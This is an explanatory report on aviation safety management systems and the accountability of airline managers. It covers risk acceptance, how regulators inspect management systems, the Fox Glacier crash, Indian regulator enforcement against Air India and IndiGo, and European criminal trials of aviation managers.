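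### Compliance monitoring

An airline can follow every rule and still have a dangerous schedule, so European guidance separates compliance monitoring from the safety manager's work. The compliance monitoring manager checks whether the organisation follows the regulations and its own procedures, and the results go to the accountable manager.

The guidance protects the independence of compliance monitoring more explicitly than that of the safety manager. EASA expects the compliance monitoring manager to have direct access to the accountable manager and to every part of the organisation, including contractors where necessary. This person should not be one of the other managers nominated to keep the organisation in compliance, such as the head of training. Nobody should audit a function, procedure or product they are responsible for. The organisation may bring in outside auditors, but they work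 under the compliance monitoring manager, and the organisation remains responsible for correcting the faults they find.

One person may be both safety manager and compliance monitoring manager. If so, the accountable manager must make sure that both functions have sufficient resources. Compliance monitoring also covers the safety management procedures, so the rule on independence would require somebody else to audit the part of the system that the safety manager runs.

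The UK CAA's *AMC1 145.A.200(a)(1) Management system* allows the safety review board of a British maintenance firm to also review the results of compliance monitoring and check on the corrections. This seems useful because the board may see repeated late inspections as a sign of too few mechanics, while an auditor may treat them as a paperwork fault.

### Who may accept a risk?

ICAO, EASA and the FAA let each company decide which levels of management may accept which risks. The FAA suggests the level should depend on the size of the risk and how much of the operation it affects. A cargo manager with the right expertise could accept a risk within the cargo department. A medium- or high-risk flight might need approval from the chief pilot or the director of operations. For large-scale decisions, the accountable executive may be the only appropriate person. When a risk involves several departments,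 their managers may have to decide jointly. A company also needs trained deputies, so that no unqualified person accepts risks while a manager is on holiday or dealing with an emergency.

Many companies use a risk matrix to decide how far up a decision should go. The FAA's sample matrix has five levels of severity and five of likelihood:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor | Negligible |
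|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Occasional | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Remote | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Extremely improbable | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The company rates the severity and likelihood of an accident or incident that a hazard could cause, not the hazard itself. If the hazard is ice on a runway, for example, the company rates the severity and likelihood of an aircraft sliding off. The FAA advises using reasonable expert judgement about severity instead of assuming the worst outcome imaginable.

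The matrix looks more exact than it is. A catastrophic accident counts as a high risk if its likelihood is "remote", but as a low one if it is "extremely improbable". Few airlines have had enough accidents to tell the two likelihoods apart. The FAA recommends consulting accident statistics and the company's own records, but it accepts that the ratings often rest on the judgement of the managers who run the process, and those managers may also be the ones who want the change.

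At a hypothetical airline that uses this matrix, the safety manual lets the manager of a process accept low risks and a department head accept medium ones. Nobody may accept a high risk, so the company must reduce it or abandon the plan. Any large expense needs the accountable manager's approval.

The commercial department wants to add a late evening return flight on six routes next summer without hiring more pilots. The schedule complies with the legal limits on working hours, but many crews would land after midnight, and the airline would use up most of its reserve crews, who replace sick colleagues. The safety manager goes through the plan with the crew-scheduling manager and several pilots. Last summer, crews flying a similar pattern on two routes filed 14 fatigue reports, three of which described mistakes during landing. The group decides the accident to worry about is an aircraft running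 off the end of the runway. The safety manager rates its severity as hazardous and its likelihood as occasional, which makes the risk high.

The director of flight operations disagrees. None of last summer's mistakes damaged an aircraft, so the director considers the likelihood remote. That would lower the risk by only one row, but to medium, which the director could accept without consulting anyone. The safety manager cannot overrule the director or block the schedule, but can take the 14 reports to the accountable manager and ask to have the plan discussed at the next review board. Without direct access to the accountable manager, the safety manager might have no way to take the matter beyond the director.

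At the board, the accountable manager agrees with the higher rating. The safety manager suggests hiring 12 reserve pilots so that nobody has to fly the late return on consecutive nights. The group expects this to make a runway accident remote, and the director could then properly accept the remaining medium risk. The pilots would cost $2.4 million a year, and the new flights would bring in $3 million before that expense. The head of the commercial department points out that hiring them would take most of the profit.

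The accountable manager must now either pay for the reserve crews or drop the flights. The manager cannot approve the schedule and put off hiring until autumn, because the risk would stay high all summer. If the manager pays, the airline must also consider whether the remedy creates new hazards, such as pairing two recently hired pilots on the same late flight. The safety manager then checks that the new pilots are trained before the schedule begins, and tells the board whether fatigue reports are falling. If they are not, the board must reconsider the plan.

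### When one person holds several roles

A company with a handful of employees cannot give each of these posts to a different person. ECAST's example of a small operator has two aircraft, two operations officers and five part-time pilots, and its accountable manager is also the chief pilot. One operations officer works part-time as the safety manager, and a pilot works part-time as the quality manager. This keeps the safety role separate from the pilots, but the safety manager may have to tell the accountable manager that the manager's own flying is a hazard.

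Advice differs on how much the safety manager's job may overlap with other roles. For small training organisations with simple operations, EASA allows the safety manager to be the accountable manager or someone with an operational role. The FAA suggests that a small company could add the duties to an existing job, such as operations manager, and does not expect it to hire anyone. *Safety Manager*, an article from the aviation safety library SKYbrary, is stricter, advising that whoever runs the SMS in a small organisation should not also directly manage operational staff, because of the possible conflict of interest.

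In a non-binding Note, ICAO permits the safety manager to have other duties "provided these do not result in any conflicts of interest". Until November 2026, the Note began by making this depend on the company's size and the complexity of its work. Amendment 2 removed those words, so the condition now applies in the same terms to a charter firm with three aircraft and an airline with 300.

A small firm would find it very hard to meet the condition literally. An operations manager who assigns flights and also rates their risks has a conflict of interest almost by definition. If the accountable manager is also the safety manager, access to senior management is not a problem, but there is no independent advice. A more realistic aim is to have different people make particular decisions. For example, the operations manager could run the safety training and maintain the documents, while a senior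 pilot who does not assign flights reviews the risk ratings.

Even an organisation with 20 or fewer full-time staff may not be entitled to a simple structure, because EASA may treat it as complex if it contracts out much of its work or flies in risky conditions. A training organisation that uses full flight simulators always counts as complex, however few people it employs.

British maintenance firms and manufacturers may do without a formal review board if their size and the nature of their work justify it. They need a risk assessment and the agreement of the UK CAA, which then expects the safety manager to take over the board's tasks. One of these is to ensure that the firm provides appropriate resources. A safety manager with no budget has to ask the accountable manager for the money, without the support of a board.

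Small firms also find it harder to keep safety reports confidential. If only two mechanics were on shift, the owner will probably know who reported a missing tool. The FAA suggests a policy against reprisals, so that employees can report hazards even when colleagues are likely to know who made the report. Companies may accept anonymous reports, but then nobody can ask the author what happened next.

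## How does a regulator check that the accountability is real?

A regulator checks an accountable manager when the person takes the post, and again during inspections for as long as the company holds its certificate. The first check relies mostly on documents. Inspections are harder, because the inspector has to find out whether the manager uses the authority that the documents describe.

### Accepting the person

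When an airline applies for a certificate, EASA expects details about its accountable manager. The most useful detail is probably the explanation of how that person will finance the airline's activities. An inspector can compare it with the company's spending limits and ask who could overrule the manager.

On a UK CAA form for organisations under its aircrew rules, the accountable manager signs to nominate other senior managers, but a company director must sign to appoint a new accountable manager. The regulator then does a desk review of the submission and emails its acceptance or rejection with a report. Airlines must submit *CAA Form 4 Management Personnel* and an online notice of the change, and the regulator won't process either without the other.

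In the European Union, an airline needs the authority's approval before it changes its accountable manager, because ORO.GEN.130 requires prior approval for changes to an airline's lines of accountability. The authority granted the certificate partly because one person could pay for safe operations, and a successor with the same title may have a smaller budget or a more demanding parent company. If the authority learned of the change only afterwards, the airline could already be flying under someone who could not fund a repair.

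Some authorities also interview candidates. Inspectors at CASA, Australia's regulator, use the form *Record of interview ops 10 key personnel assessment* (2024) to interview nominees for senior management roles. They ask nominees to describe their accountabilities under the regulations and how they intend to meet them. They also ask about the company's policy on managing change and the nominee's part in it. The inspector writes down each answer and marks it satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Oman CAA's *Interview Checklist Nominated Post Holder Accountable Manager* (2024) starts with education and requires at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field, such as aviation management, business administration or engineering.

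A candidate's degree is little evidence that they control a budget, and a well-briefed candidate can recite the regulations. The Australian question about intentions is better, but the answer is still a promise. An inspector could learn more by asking who in the company can refuse the candidate money, and then asking that person the same question.

### Plans and declarations in the United States

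The FAA checks safety management systems at different times, depending on what the company does and whether it already has a certificate.

| Company | What it must do under the 2024 rule | When the FAA checks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airline | Update its SMS, without sending the changes for acceptance | During normal oversight |
| Existing charter or air tour operator | Put an SMS in place and send a declaration of compliance by 28 May 2027 | During routine surveillance |
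| New airline, charter or air tour operator | Show that it has an SMS when it applies | Before it may operate |
| Existing manufacturer | Send a plan within six months of 28 May 2024 and have an SMS by 28 May 2027 | When it reviews the plan, then during oversight |
| New manufacturer | Send a plan before it receives a production certificate | When it reviews the plan, then during oversight |

In a declaration of compliance, the operator itself states that it has developed and implemented an SMS. It must keep its processes and procedures available for inspectors, but it can send the declaration without waiting for an inspector. A charter company could therefore declare compliance before anyone from the FAA has asked its accountable executive about the system.

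Several industry groups objected to this arrangement, saying that operators would have no chance to consult the FAA before it began overseeing their systems and so might break the rule without knowing it. They asked for a phased introduction, which would also have given inspectors time to learn. The FAA refused, but it extended the deadline from 24 months to 36 and said operators could still contact it for help.

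The only SMS requirement a new manufacturer must meet to get a production certificate is to submit the plan. It then has 36 months to put the system in place, so it can legally build aircraft with an incomplete SMS for most of that time. The plan at least gives inspectors dates and tasks to check, which a one-off declaration does not.

### The four grades

European authorities can use a common guide, EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023), to judge how well a company's system works. It covers the twelve elements of ICAO's framework and European requirements such as compliance monitoring. Inspectors give each item one of four grades: present, suitable, operating or effective. SM ICG, an international safety management group, uses the same four grades in its *SMS Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2019).

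The grades for two items show how the standard rises:

| Grade | General meaning | Safety policy | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The company has documented the item | The accountable manager has signed a policy | The policy promises appropriate resources |
| Suitable | The item fits the company's size, complexity and risks | The policy is easy to read and written for this company | The company has a process for assessing needs, and the right managers discuss them |
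| Operating | The item is in use and produces results | The company reviews the policy periodically | The company assesses its resources and acts on shortfalls |
| Effective | The item achieves its purpose and improves safety | The accountable manager understands the policy and is "fully engaged in implementing it" | The company forecasts shortfalls and acts on them |

The criteria for safety culture also cover the accountable manager. A company reaches "operating" only if the accountable manager and other key managers promote the policy among the people doing the work. To reach "effective", it must regularly review the policy and its implementation with the accountable manager and senior management.

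Before a company gets its first certificate, every process should be present and suitable. The authority can check much of this from documents, but EASA considers a visit useful because inspectors can interview the accountable manager about the system and ask staff whether they follow it. By the end of the first inspection cycle, every process should also be operating. EASA doesn't set a deadline for processes to become "effective".

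EASA introduces the tool as non-binding and warns authorities against using it as a checklist. An inspector who checks every line may push a small firm into building an elaborate system and still miss the firm's main risk. EASA suggests it may be better to start by asking what the company's risks are, how it knows about them, what it does about them and how it knows that this works. An accountable manager who has read the safety reports should be able to answer these questions without much help.

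Some authorities may want to turn the grades into a score. EASA advises them to give far more points for "effective" than for the lower grades, so that companies try to reach it, but it advises against setting a pass mark. It also warns that scores can encourage the wrong behaviour. A company that wants a high score has a reason to hide its problems from the inspector.

### What would count as evidence

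The imaginary airline that planned late return flights on six routes has a signed safety policy promising adequate resources. That policy is enough for "present", but to judge whether the accountable manager is engaged, an inspector has to follow a decision through the company.

An inspector could start with the money. The safety manager had suggested hiring 12 reserve pilots at $2.4 million a year. EASA tells inspectors to compare the resources a company planned with those it has, so the inspector could check how many of the 12 were trained and on the roster when the flights began. If the accountable manager approved the full budget but the airline had only five of the pilots by midsummer, the approval did not control the risk.

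The minutes of the safety review board should show who chaired the meeting, what the board heard about the 14 fatigue reports and why it chose the higher risk rating. Minutes that say only "The board discussed fatigue" would prove very little. The inspector could then check whether the board discussed fatigue again after the flights began, and what it did if the number of reports had not fallen.

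An inspector can also check whether the accountable manager has ever cancelled or delayed a profitable plan because of its risk, which would show that the authority is real. A record with no refusals is harder to interpret, because the company may plan carefully or its managers may rate risks low enough to avoid asking for higher approval. The inspector could look at risks that a department head rated just below the level that requires that approval, and ask the people who reported the hazards whether they agree with the ratings.

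The inspector in this example interviews the accountable manager last, after learning what to ask. The manager should be able to name the airline's largest risks, explain the decision about the reserve pilots and say what would have made the airline drop the flights. A manager who turns to the safety manager for each answer may have signed papers that someone else prepared. EASA also advises interviewing staff. If the manager describes an open reporting system but the pilots say they are afraid to use it, the inspector should probably give more weight to the pilots' account.

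A company can prepare for each of these checks by coaching its manager or editing its minutes. It is harder to falsify the training records, rosters, fatigue reports and board papers so that they all agree.

In Britain, the regulator also meets the accountable manager as a regular part of its oversight. The UK CAA's *Getting the most out of the Accountable Manager Meeting* explains that the aim is for both to have "the same broad perspective on the main risks to safety performance". The meeting covers all the areas the regulator's staff discussed at their internal review of the company, so the manager can't easily limit it to the company's best-performing department.

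### From an observation to the loss of a certificate

European inspectors record a problem as either a finding, which the company must correct, or an observation, which suggests an improvement. EASA links the choice to the four grades. If a process is not both present and suitable when a company first applies, the authority should refuse the approval. If a process in an established company is not operating, the inspector should raise a finding. If it is operating but not effective, the inspector should normally make only an observation, unless the company has repeatedly ignored signs that its system does not work or has done nothing to improve it.

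The check has a serious limit. An accountable manager could sign the policy, review it on schedule and chair the meetings while taking little interest in any of it, and still be rated "operating" on every item. The inspector can note the lack of interest in the report but usually can't compel a change, because inspectors can raise findings only against the rules, and the rules don't require a manager to be interested.

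Findings have two levels under ARO.GEN.350, the EU rule for authorities that oversee airlines. A level 2 finding is a failure to comply that could lower safety. The airline initially gets up to three months to correct it. If the airline does not produce an acceptable plan or carry it out in time, the authority raises the finding to level 1. A level 1 finding is a significant failure to comply that lowers safety or seriously endangers flights. The authority must immediately stop or limit the activity, and can revoke the airline's certificate, or limit or suspend it until the airline has corrected the failure.

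Having no accountable manager is automatically a level 1 finding, which the rule treats as an emergency, but having one in name only may lead to no more than an observation.

Regulators can inspect an airline less often if it performs well. EU authorities normally plan their oversight of an airline over 24 months, and can extend this period if the airline identifies hazards effectively, controls changes, has no level 1 findings and corrects other faults on time. Before an extension, EASA advises that every process should be at least operating, and that hazard identification, risk assessment and mitigation, management of change, and compliance monitoring should be effective. EASA does not include the accountable manager's engagement among the processes that should be effective, although it would be hard to keep those four effective for long without money and attention from senior management.

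### Who checks the regulators?

Amendment 2 to Annex 19 now requires states to assess SMSs periodically. The European tool already provides for these assessments and takes a draft of the amendment into account. A state that has relied on accepting a company's manual once will have to send inspectors back to see whether the company follows it.

Under its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, ICAO checks whether a state's government has the laws, qualified inspectors and procedures to oversee its aviation industry, and whether the government resolves the safety problems it finds. A good result makes competent inspections more likely, but the audit doesn't assess individual airlines or their accountable managers.

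The airline industry also audits itself through IOSA, the operational safety audit of the International Air Transport Association (IATA). IATA requires its member airlines to pass the audit and renew it, usually every two years. The audit covers an airline's management and safety system as well as its flying and maintenance. An airline that fails can lose its IATA membership and its place on the IOSA register, which matters to other airlines that want to sell seats on its flights. Only a state can take away the airline's certificate.

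Regulators disagree about how much weight to give outside audits. EASA lets authorities consider giving credit to a company that has met an industry standard. When business aviation operators asked the FAA to accept systems approved by third parties, it replied that outside approval does not replace its own requirements. Companies may reuse the work, but they must still meet every part of the FAA's rule. Giving credit saves inspectors time, but an authority that gives too much no longer has an independent view of the company.

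### Fox Glacier: what the inspectors knew

On 21 November 2015, a sightseeing helicopter crashed on Fox Glacier in New Zealand, killing the pilot and all six passengers. *Final Report AO-2015-007* (2019), by the country's independent accident investigator, TAIC, concluded that the pilot had very likely lost awareness of the helicopter's height in poor visibility. Investigators could not recover all the wreckage but thought a mechanical failure was unlikely. They also found that the pilot lacked the training and experience for the responsibility the company had assigned.

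The company had 13 helicopters. Its owner was both chief executive and the manager responsible for flight operations. New Zealand's rules defined the chief executive's authority much as Europe defines the accountable manager's. The chief executive said a pilot could reach the company's top category, which allowed unsupervised flying, after four to five years and at least 3,000 hours. The pilot in the accident had 1,792 hours. The chief executive had signed a form putting the pilot in that category, dated 24 October 2015, 17 days after the pilot rejoined the company.

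The regulator had approved a training manager whose job was to prevent this kind of mistake. But the manager worked full-time for another company, had last trained anyone for the helicopter firm in January 2012 and had little contact with it afterwards. A more junior training supervisor did the work instead, although the company had no approval to train its own pilots. On EASA's scale, the training manager's post was "present" in the company's documents but not "operating".

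In February 2016, New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority wrote to the chief executive that it "had been led to believe" the training manager was active. The complaint had some basis. In October 2012 the training manager had signed an application to remain in the post, and during a March 2015 audit that examined pilot training, the chief executive had not mentioned the manager's absence.

But TAIC found that the authority's own inspectors had known about the situation for years:

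- In March 2011, an audit report noted that the company might have to replace the training manager. The authority renewed the company's certificate the next year with the same senior people.
- In January 2015, the company asked to replace the training manager with either the chief executive or the training supervisor. The authority declined the request.
- Before the March 2015 audit, the inspector wrote that the training manager might not be fulfilling the role, and that this could lead to an accident. The audit plan included no interviews with senior managers, and the auditors raised no findings.
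- In September 2015, inspectors visited again and noted that the training supervisor was in effect acting as training manager. They later said they had told the supervisor to stop training immediately, but the supervisor did not remember this, and they had made no notes of the visit before the crash.

The authority's claim may accurately describe what its senior officials believed. Without formal findings, its internal processes did not ensure that those officials knew what the inspectors had seen. The inspectors also had reasons to be lenient. They thought the training supervisor had improved the company's standards, and they disagreed among themselves about what the rules allowed a supervisor with that qualification to teach.

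TAIC had warned the authority about this weakness in February 2014, after a different operator's aircraft ran off a runway. It recommended that serious problems with management should always result in findings. The authority replied that it had already addressed this with a 2011 policy of raising a finding whenever performance fell below the required standard. TAIC closed the recommendation in June 2015, five months before the helicopter crashed.

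The authority suspended the company's certificate in May 2016, six months after the accident, and revoked it in June at the company's request. It later successfully prosecuted the company. In September 2016 it certified a new company with the same owner, who no longer held a senior post. An inspector would still need to ask whether the new chief executive could spend money without the owner's consent.

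The authority accepted that its oversight of the company, particularly from 2010 to 2012, had been less rigorous than its policies required. Its director, Graeme Harris, told RNZ (2019), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the investigation portrayed "a confronting picture" of ineffective oversight. The authority also hired the accounting firm PwC to review 200 inspections from 2014 to 2018. By March 2019, the unfinished review had found no other operator with significant problems that inspectors had missed or left unresolved.

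The case is strong evidence about inspections because the authority had the important facts before the accident. It had asked for senior managers to attend the opening meeting of each audit, yet the training manager attended none between March 2011 and late 2015. If an inspector had insisted on a half-hour interview and recorded the answers as a finding, the authority would have had to decide what to do. But this was only one operator, although its helicopter fleet was among the largest in New Zealand, and a different pilot might have crashed in the same weather.

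### Are there enough inspectors?

The New Zealand unit that oversaw the helicopter company had posts for six flight operations inspectors and six airworthiness inspectors. These inspectors were responsible for about 100 commercial operators with more than 200 helicopters, and they prioritised issuing certificates over checking companies that already had them. That workload makes short audits understandable, but more inspectors would not have solved the problem at Fox Glacier if they too had kept what they knew in informal notes.

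American operators raised both concerns when the FAA proposed to extend its SMS rule. One commenter wrote that staffing at the FAA's local offices was critically low and that the agency would need many more people to review and approve the companies' plans. Others complained that inspectors were poorly trained, and that the guidance was unclear and inspectors interpreted it differently. Inconsistent interpretation is a particular problem for accountable executives, because the tests of whether they "control" money and staff leave a lot to judgement.

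The FAA replied that it was training its inspectors and engineers, had updated their guidance and expected to hold outreach sessions for the industry. It did not say how many inspectors it would add. Some commenters wanted the FAA to approve outside consultants or delegate part of the work to them, but it declined to set up such a programme. This keeps the judgement with the regulator but leaves all the work to its own staff.

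The FAA had overseen SMS at the large airlines for years, but it had less experience with the newly covered companies. In October 2023, its voluntary programme included 45 charter and commuter operators. Thirty manufacturers had joined a similar programme, but the FAA had accepted the systems of only five.

Existing charter and air tour operators have until 28 May 2027, now less than six months away, to send the FAA their declarations. The FAA can easily identify operators that don't send one. But it will have to send inspectors to find those whose accountable executive has signed a declaration for a system that nobody uses, and the rule sets no date by which inspectors must have visited every operator.

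## What happens to accountable managers when safety fails?

After a safety failure, the regulator can act against the accountable manager personally, usually by issuing a warning. It can also fine the company, impose restrictions on it or withdraw its certificate. Prosecutors can bring charges under general criminal law, which applies to mechanics and chief executives alike. These consequences often fall on different people. In India's recent cases, the airlines owed the largest fines, more junior staff lost their posts, and the accountable managers received reprimands.

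The Indian cases are useful because India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), refers to the accountable manager by title in its enforcement orders. Since 2025 it has done so in orders involving each of the country's two largest airlines.

### Air India

Tata Group took over Air India in 2022, and Campbell Wilson became chief executive that May. He was also the accountable manager when the DGCA acted against the airline in 2025 and 2026.

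An earlier case, from 2024, began with a rostering mistake. Air India had paired a first officer who was not yet cleared for normal flights with a captain who was not a trainer. According to The Free Press Journal's *DGCA Slaps Air India With A ₹90 Lakh Fine*, the airline reported this voluntarily on 10 July. The DGCA inspected its scheduling office the next day, and on 23 August announced fines of Rs 99 lakh, or 9.9 million rupees. (A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million.)

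Air India owed Rs 90 lakh (roughly $100,000) of the Rs 99 lakh in fines, although official accounts differ on whether the company or its accountable manager had to pay it. The DGCA's announcement in August imposed the Rs 90 lakh on "Air India Limited". Deccan Herald's *Air India fined Rs 90 lakh by DGCA* (2024) reports that the director of operations was to pay another Rs 6 lakh and the director of training Rs 3 lakh, which completes the total and leaves no separate fine for the accountable manager. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Penalty to Airlines* (2024), a written answer to parliament, lists a penalty of Rs 90 lakh "on the Accountable Manager, M/s Air India", but the ministry apparently used the manager's title to mean the company.

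The DGCA fined the two directors personally and suspended the director of training for six months. The ministry told parliament that the penalties and the suspension had sent "a strong message". Air India gave senior managers more oversight of scheduling and added a software lock to stop junior staff from overriding the system's restrictions.

Ten months after the rostering mistake, Air India broke a different scheduling rule when its flights from Bengaluru to London on 16 and 17 May 2025 each exceeded the 10-hour limit on flight time. The airline said it had misinterpreted a permission meant to ease the effects of a border-related airspace closure, and that it had corrected the error as soon as it learned what the permission allowed.

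On 20 June the DGCA ordered Air India to remove a divisional vice president, a chief manager of crew scheduling and a planning executive from crew scheduling roles. It cited "systemic failures in scheduling protocol and oversights", according to Dubai Eye's *Air India warned for breaching pilots' flight duty timings*. It also complained that the airline had not strictly disciplined the officials the DGCA considered directly responsible. In the meantime, Air India's chief operations officer directly oversaw the operations control centre.

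That day the DGCA also gave the airline seven days to explain why the regulator should not take action over the accountable manager's failure to ensure compliance. It found the reply unsatisfactory. In an order dated 11 August, it warned the accountable manager to "exercise utmost diligence and responsibility" in complying with the rules, according to The Week's *DGCA finds Air India response on crew duty time violations unsatisfactory*. NDTV's *DGCA Issues Warning To Air India, Seeks Stricter Compliance* (2025) reports that the letter cited specific paragraphs of the regulations that the accountable manager had failed to ensure the airline followed. The letter contained no accusation that Wilson had planned or approved the flights.

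Three months later, Air India flew an Airbus A320 with passengers eight times in two days without a valid airworthiness review certificate, the document showing that an aircraft has passed its annual checks. The aircraft came from Vistara, which had merged into Air India. According to Aviation A2Z's *DGCA Fines Air India Over Aircraft Certificate Lapse* (2026), 69 other aircraft from Vistara had their certificates renewed, but this one was on the ground waiting for an engine. After the engine change, staff released it for service without renewing its certificate. Air India reported the flights to the DGCA on 26 November, the day after the last of them.

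The DGCA fined Air India Rs 1 crore, about $110,000, on 5 February 2026. Its order found the accountable manager "on behalf of Air India" to be "blameworthy", according to ThePrint's *Aviation watchdog fines Air India $110,350 for permitless Airbus flight* (2026). This wording supports the same reading of the Rs 90 lakh penalty from 2024, because the DGCA again blamed the manager as the company's representative and fined the company.

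Subordinates again faced more practical consequences. Aviation A2Z reports that the DGCA told the airline to remove some engineering managers, while ch-aviation's *Air India fined 110k for flying unairworthy A320neo* says it suspended two senior executives from the part of the company that manages airworthiness. Air India had already suspended staff connected with the decision to release the aircraft. Its internal investigation found "systemic failures" but also blamed the pilots for not following pre-takeoff procedures.

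### IndiGo

IndiGo's case concerned mass cancellations rather than a near-accident, but they stemmed from a safety rule. In early 2024, India published rules that tightened limits on pilots' duty hours and night flying and required longer rest. It phased them in, with full compliance due by November 2025, but IndiGo did not prepare adequately. The Wire (2026) reports that between 3 and 5 December 2025 the airline cancelled more than 2,500 flights and delayed over 1,800, affecting more than 300,000 passengers.

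The DGCA first sent the chief executive, Pieter Elbers, a notice demanding an explanation within 24 hours. It told him "you have failed in your duty" to arrange reliable operations, according to DW. The accountable manager, however, was Isidre Porqueras, the chief operating officer.

A four-member committee then investigated and blamed "over-optimisation of operations", weak roster planning, poor software and inadequate management oversight. It found that IndiGo had left itself too little slack to recover from disruption. An airline that uses nearly all its available pilot hours makes more money while everything goes well, but has no spare crews when the rules require more rest.

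IndiGo's parent company set out the resulting eight orders in InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026), a filing to the stock exchanges. The DGCA:

- fined the company Rs 22.2 crore
- required it to provide a bank guarantee of Rs 50 crore
- cautioned the chief executive for inadequate oversight of flight operations
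- warned the accountable manager for failing to assess the effect of the winter schedule and the new duty rules
- warned the senior vice president in charge of the operations control centre, and told IndiGo to relieve him of his operational duties and not to give him any accountable position
- warned three other managers responsible for flight operations and crew planning

Khaleej Times' *IndiGo fined record $2.45 million for December flight cancellations, top official fired* (2026) names the vice president as Jason Herter. Although the headline describes him as fired, the article quotes an order only to relieve him of his duties. A government source told the paper that the fine was the DGCA's largest to date.

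Most of the fine, Rs 20.4 crore, was for 68 days of failing to comply with the duty rules, or Rs 30 lakh a day. The other Rs 1.8 crore was for one-off breaches. The bank guarantee is more than twice the size of the fine and probably better designed. The bank releases it in stages as the DGCA verifies reforms in areas such as staffing, fatigue management and board oversight, so the company has a reason to keep improving after press coverage ends. This will work only if the DGCA checks the reforms properly.

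The warning to Porqueras was also more specific than the DGCA's criticism of Wilson. It concerned an assessment that an accountable manager should have made or demanded, whereas the February order blamed Wilson as the airline's representative. If a warning is more serious than a caution, as the terms suggest, Porqueras received a heavier reprimand than his own chief executive. His title of accountable manager seems to have mattered, although the DGCA may have thought that he, as chief operating officer, was closer to the schedule.

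### Why did subordinates lose their posts?

The four cases follow a similar pattern:

| Failure | Company | Accountable manager | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air India: trainee with the wrong captain, 2024 | Fined Rs 90 lakh | Named in the ministry's list, but no separate fine | Two directors fined, one also suspended |
| Air India: flights over the time limit, May 2025 | Warned | Warned | Three staff removed from crew scheduling |
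| Air India: aircraft without a valid certificate, November 2025 | Fined Rs 1 crore | Found "blameworthy" | Engineering managers removed or suspended |
| IndiGo: cancellations, December 2025 | Fined Rs 22.2 crore and required to give a Rs 50 crore guarantee | Warned | Chief executive cautioned, one vice president relieved of duties, three other managers warned |

The reported orders don't explain why the DGCA treated accountable managers more leniently. One plausible reason is that it could connect the subordinates more directly to the error. If a planner has misread the limits on flying hours, another can take over the next day, but replacing the chief executive would not correct that week's roster and might distract the airline while it tries to recover.

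Removing an accountable manager is also difficult in practice because few people at an airline have enough authority to hold the role. A regulator that forces a chief executive out of it may therefore have to force a change in who runs the company, which is a drastic response to two flights that exceeded a time limit. A fine on the company is easier to impose and to defend if the airline challenges it.

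Neither reason justifies acting only at lower levels when the regulator itself calls the failure systemic. If several schedulers make mistakes because the airline has too few of them, or because nobody has explained a new permission, removing three people does not fix the cause. The accountable manager's job is to answer for those conditions. By complaining that Air India had not disciplined the officials "directly responsible", the DGCA also encouraged the airline to look for people to blame at lower levels.

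A better order would state what the accountable manager should have known and done. For example, the regulator could require the manager to fund more schedulers by a given date and report the result in person. If the manager did not comply, the regulator would have a clear personal failure to punish and a stronger case for removal. The warning to Porqueras partly does this by identifying what he failed to assess.

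Both airlines later changed their chief executives, but these changes should not be counted as enforcement. Varghese's *IndiGo CEO Pieter Elbers resigns with immediate effect* reports that Elbers resigned in March 2026, citing personal reasons. He had received a caution two months earlier, but he wasn't the accountable manager. IndiGo chose Willie Walsh to succeed him.

Wilson then resigned in April, over a year before his contract was due to end. ThePrint's *Air India CEO Campbell Wilson steps down amid turbulent times* (2026) says he agreed to stay until the board found a successor, and CAPA's *Air India appoints new CEO and MD* (2026) reports the appointment of Tewolde Gebremariam, formerly of Ethiopian Airlines, on 5 August. If the regulator had considered Wilson unfit, he would hardly have stayed in charge for another four months. The DGCA's criticism may have contributed to his departure,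 but he was under other obvious pressures. Air India had suffered a crash in June 2025 that killed 260 people, and it was in the middle of a long and expensive rebuilding.

### Managers on trial

Criminal courts have to decide whether a defendant's own fault caused a death. Three European accidents in the 2000s led to trials of managers, with mixed results.

On 8 October 2001, an airliner taking off in fog at Milan's Linate airport hit a business jet that had strayed onto the runway. The collision killed 118 people. The airport had no working ground radar, and its taxiway signs and markings were poor. In April 2004 a Milan court convicted the controller, two senior airport officials and the former chief executive of ENAV, the Italian air traffic control company. Their sentences ranged from six and a half to eight years. Appeal judges cleared the airport officials, but Italy's highest court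 upheld the former ENAV chief's conviction in 2008.

The former ENAV chief had not been in the control tower, but his position mattered because it gave him the power and duty to deal with missing equipment and weak procedures. This case comes closest to the idea behind the accountable manager, although the prosecution relied on general criminal law, not on that title.

A Swiss court went further in holding middle managers responsible after a passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, killing 71 people. A single controller at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was covering two workstations that night while a colleague rested and technicians worked on the equipment. The controller never stood trial, because a man who had lost his family in the collision killed him in 2004.

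In September 2007 the court convicted four of the eight Skyguide employees charged. Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences for negligent homicide, and a fourth employee received a fine. The court decided the case on the managers' conduct, in particular their tolerance of a practice that left one controller alone at night. Giving someone the formal title of accountable manager would not have helped the prosecution much, since prosecutors would still have had to prove what that person knew and failed to stop.

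Courts in two countries disagreed about Helios Airways flight 522. On 14 August 2005, the aircraft failed to pressurise after leaving Larnaca, Cyprus, and the pilots lost consciousness. The aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board. A court in Cyprus acquitted the airline's managers in December 2011 because it found no causal link between them and the crash.

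A Greek court convicted three of those managers and an engineer the following April and sentenced each to ten years. The managers were the airline's chief executive, its operations manager and its former chief pilot. On appeal in 2013, judges cleared the engineer but upheld the managers' convictions. The Cypriot Supreme Court had meanwhile overturned the acquittals, but the retrial did not go ahead because the Greek courts had already dealt with the case.

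The Helios defendants held different jobs, so no single title decided the case. The courts disagreed over causation, which is the main obstacle to convicting any senior manager after an accident. A chief executive may have tolerated poor training for years, but the defence can point to a pilot who missed a warning on the day. Being the named executive makes it harder to claim that safety was somebody else's job, but it does not prove that a different decision would have prevented the crash.

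### When the company stands trial

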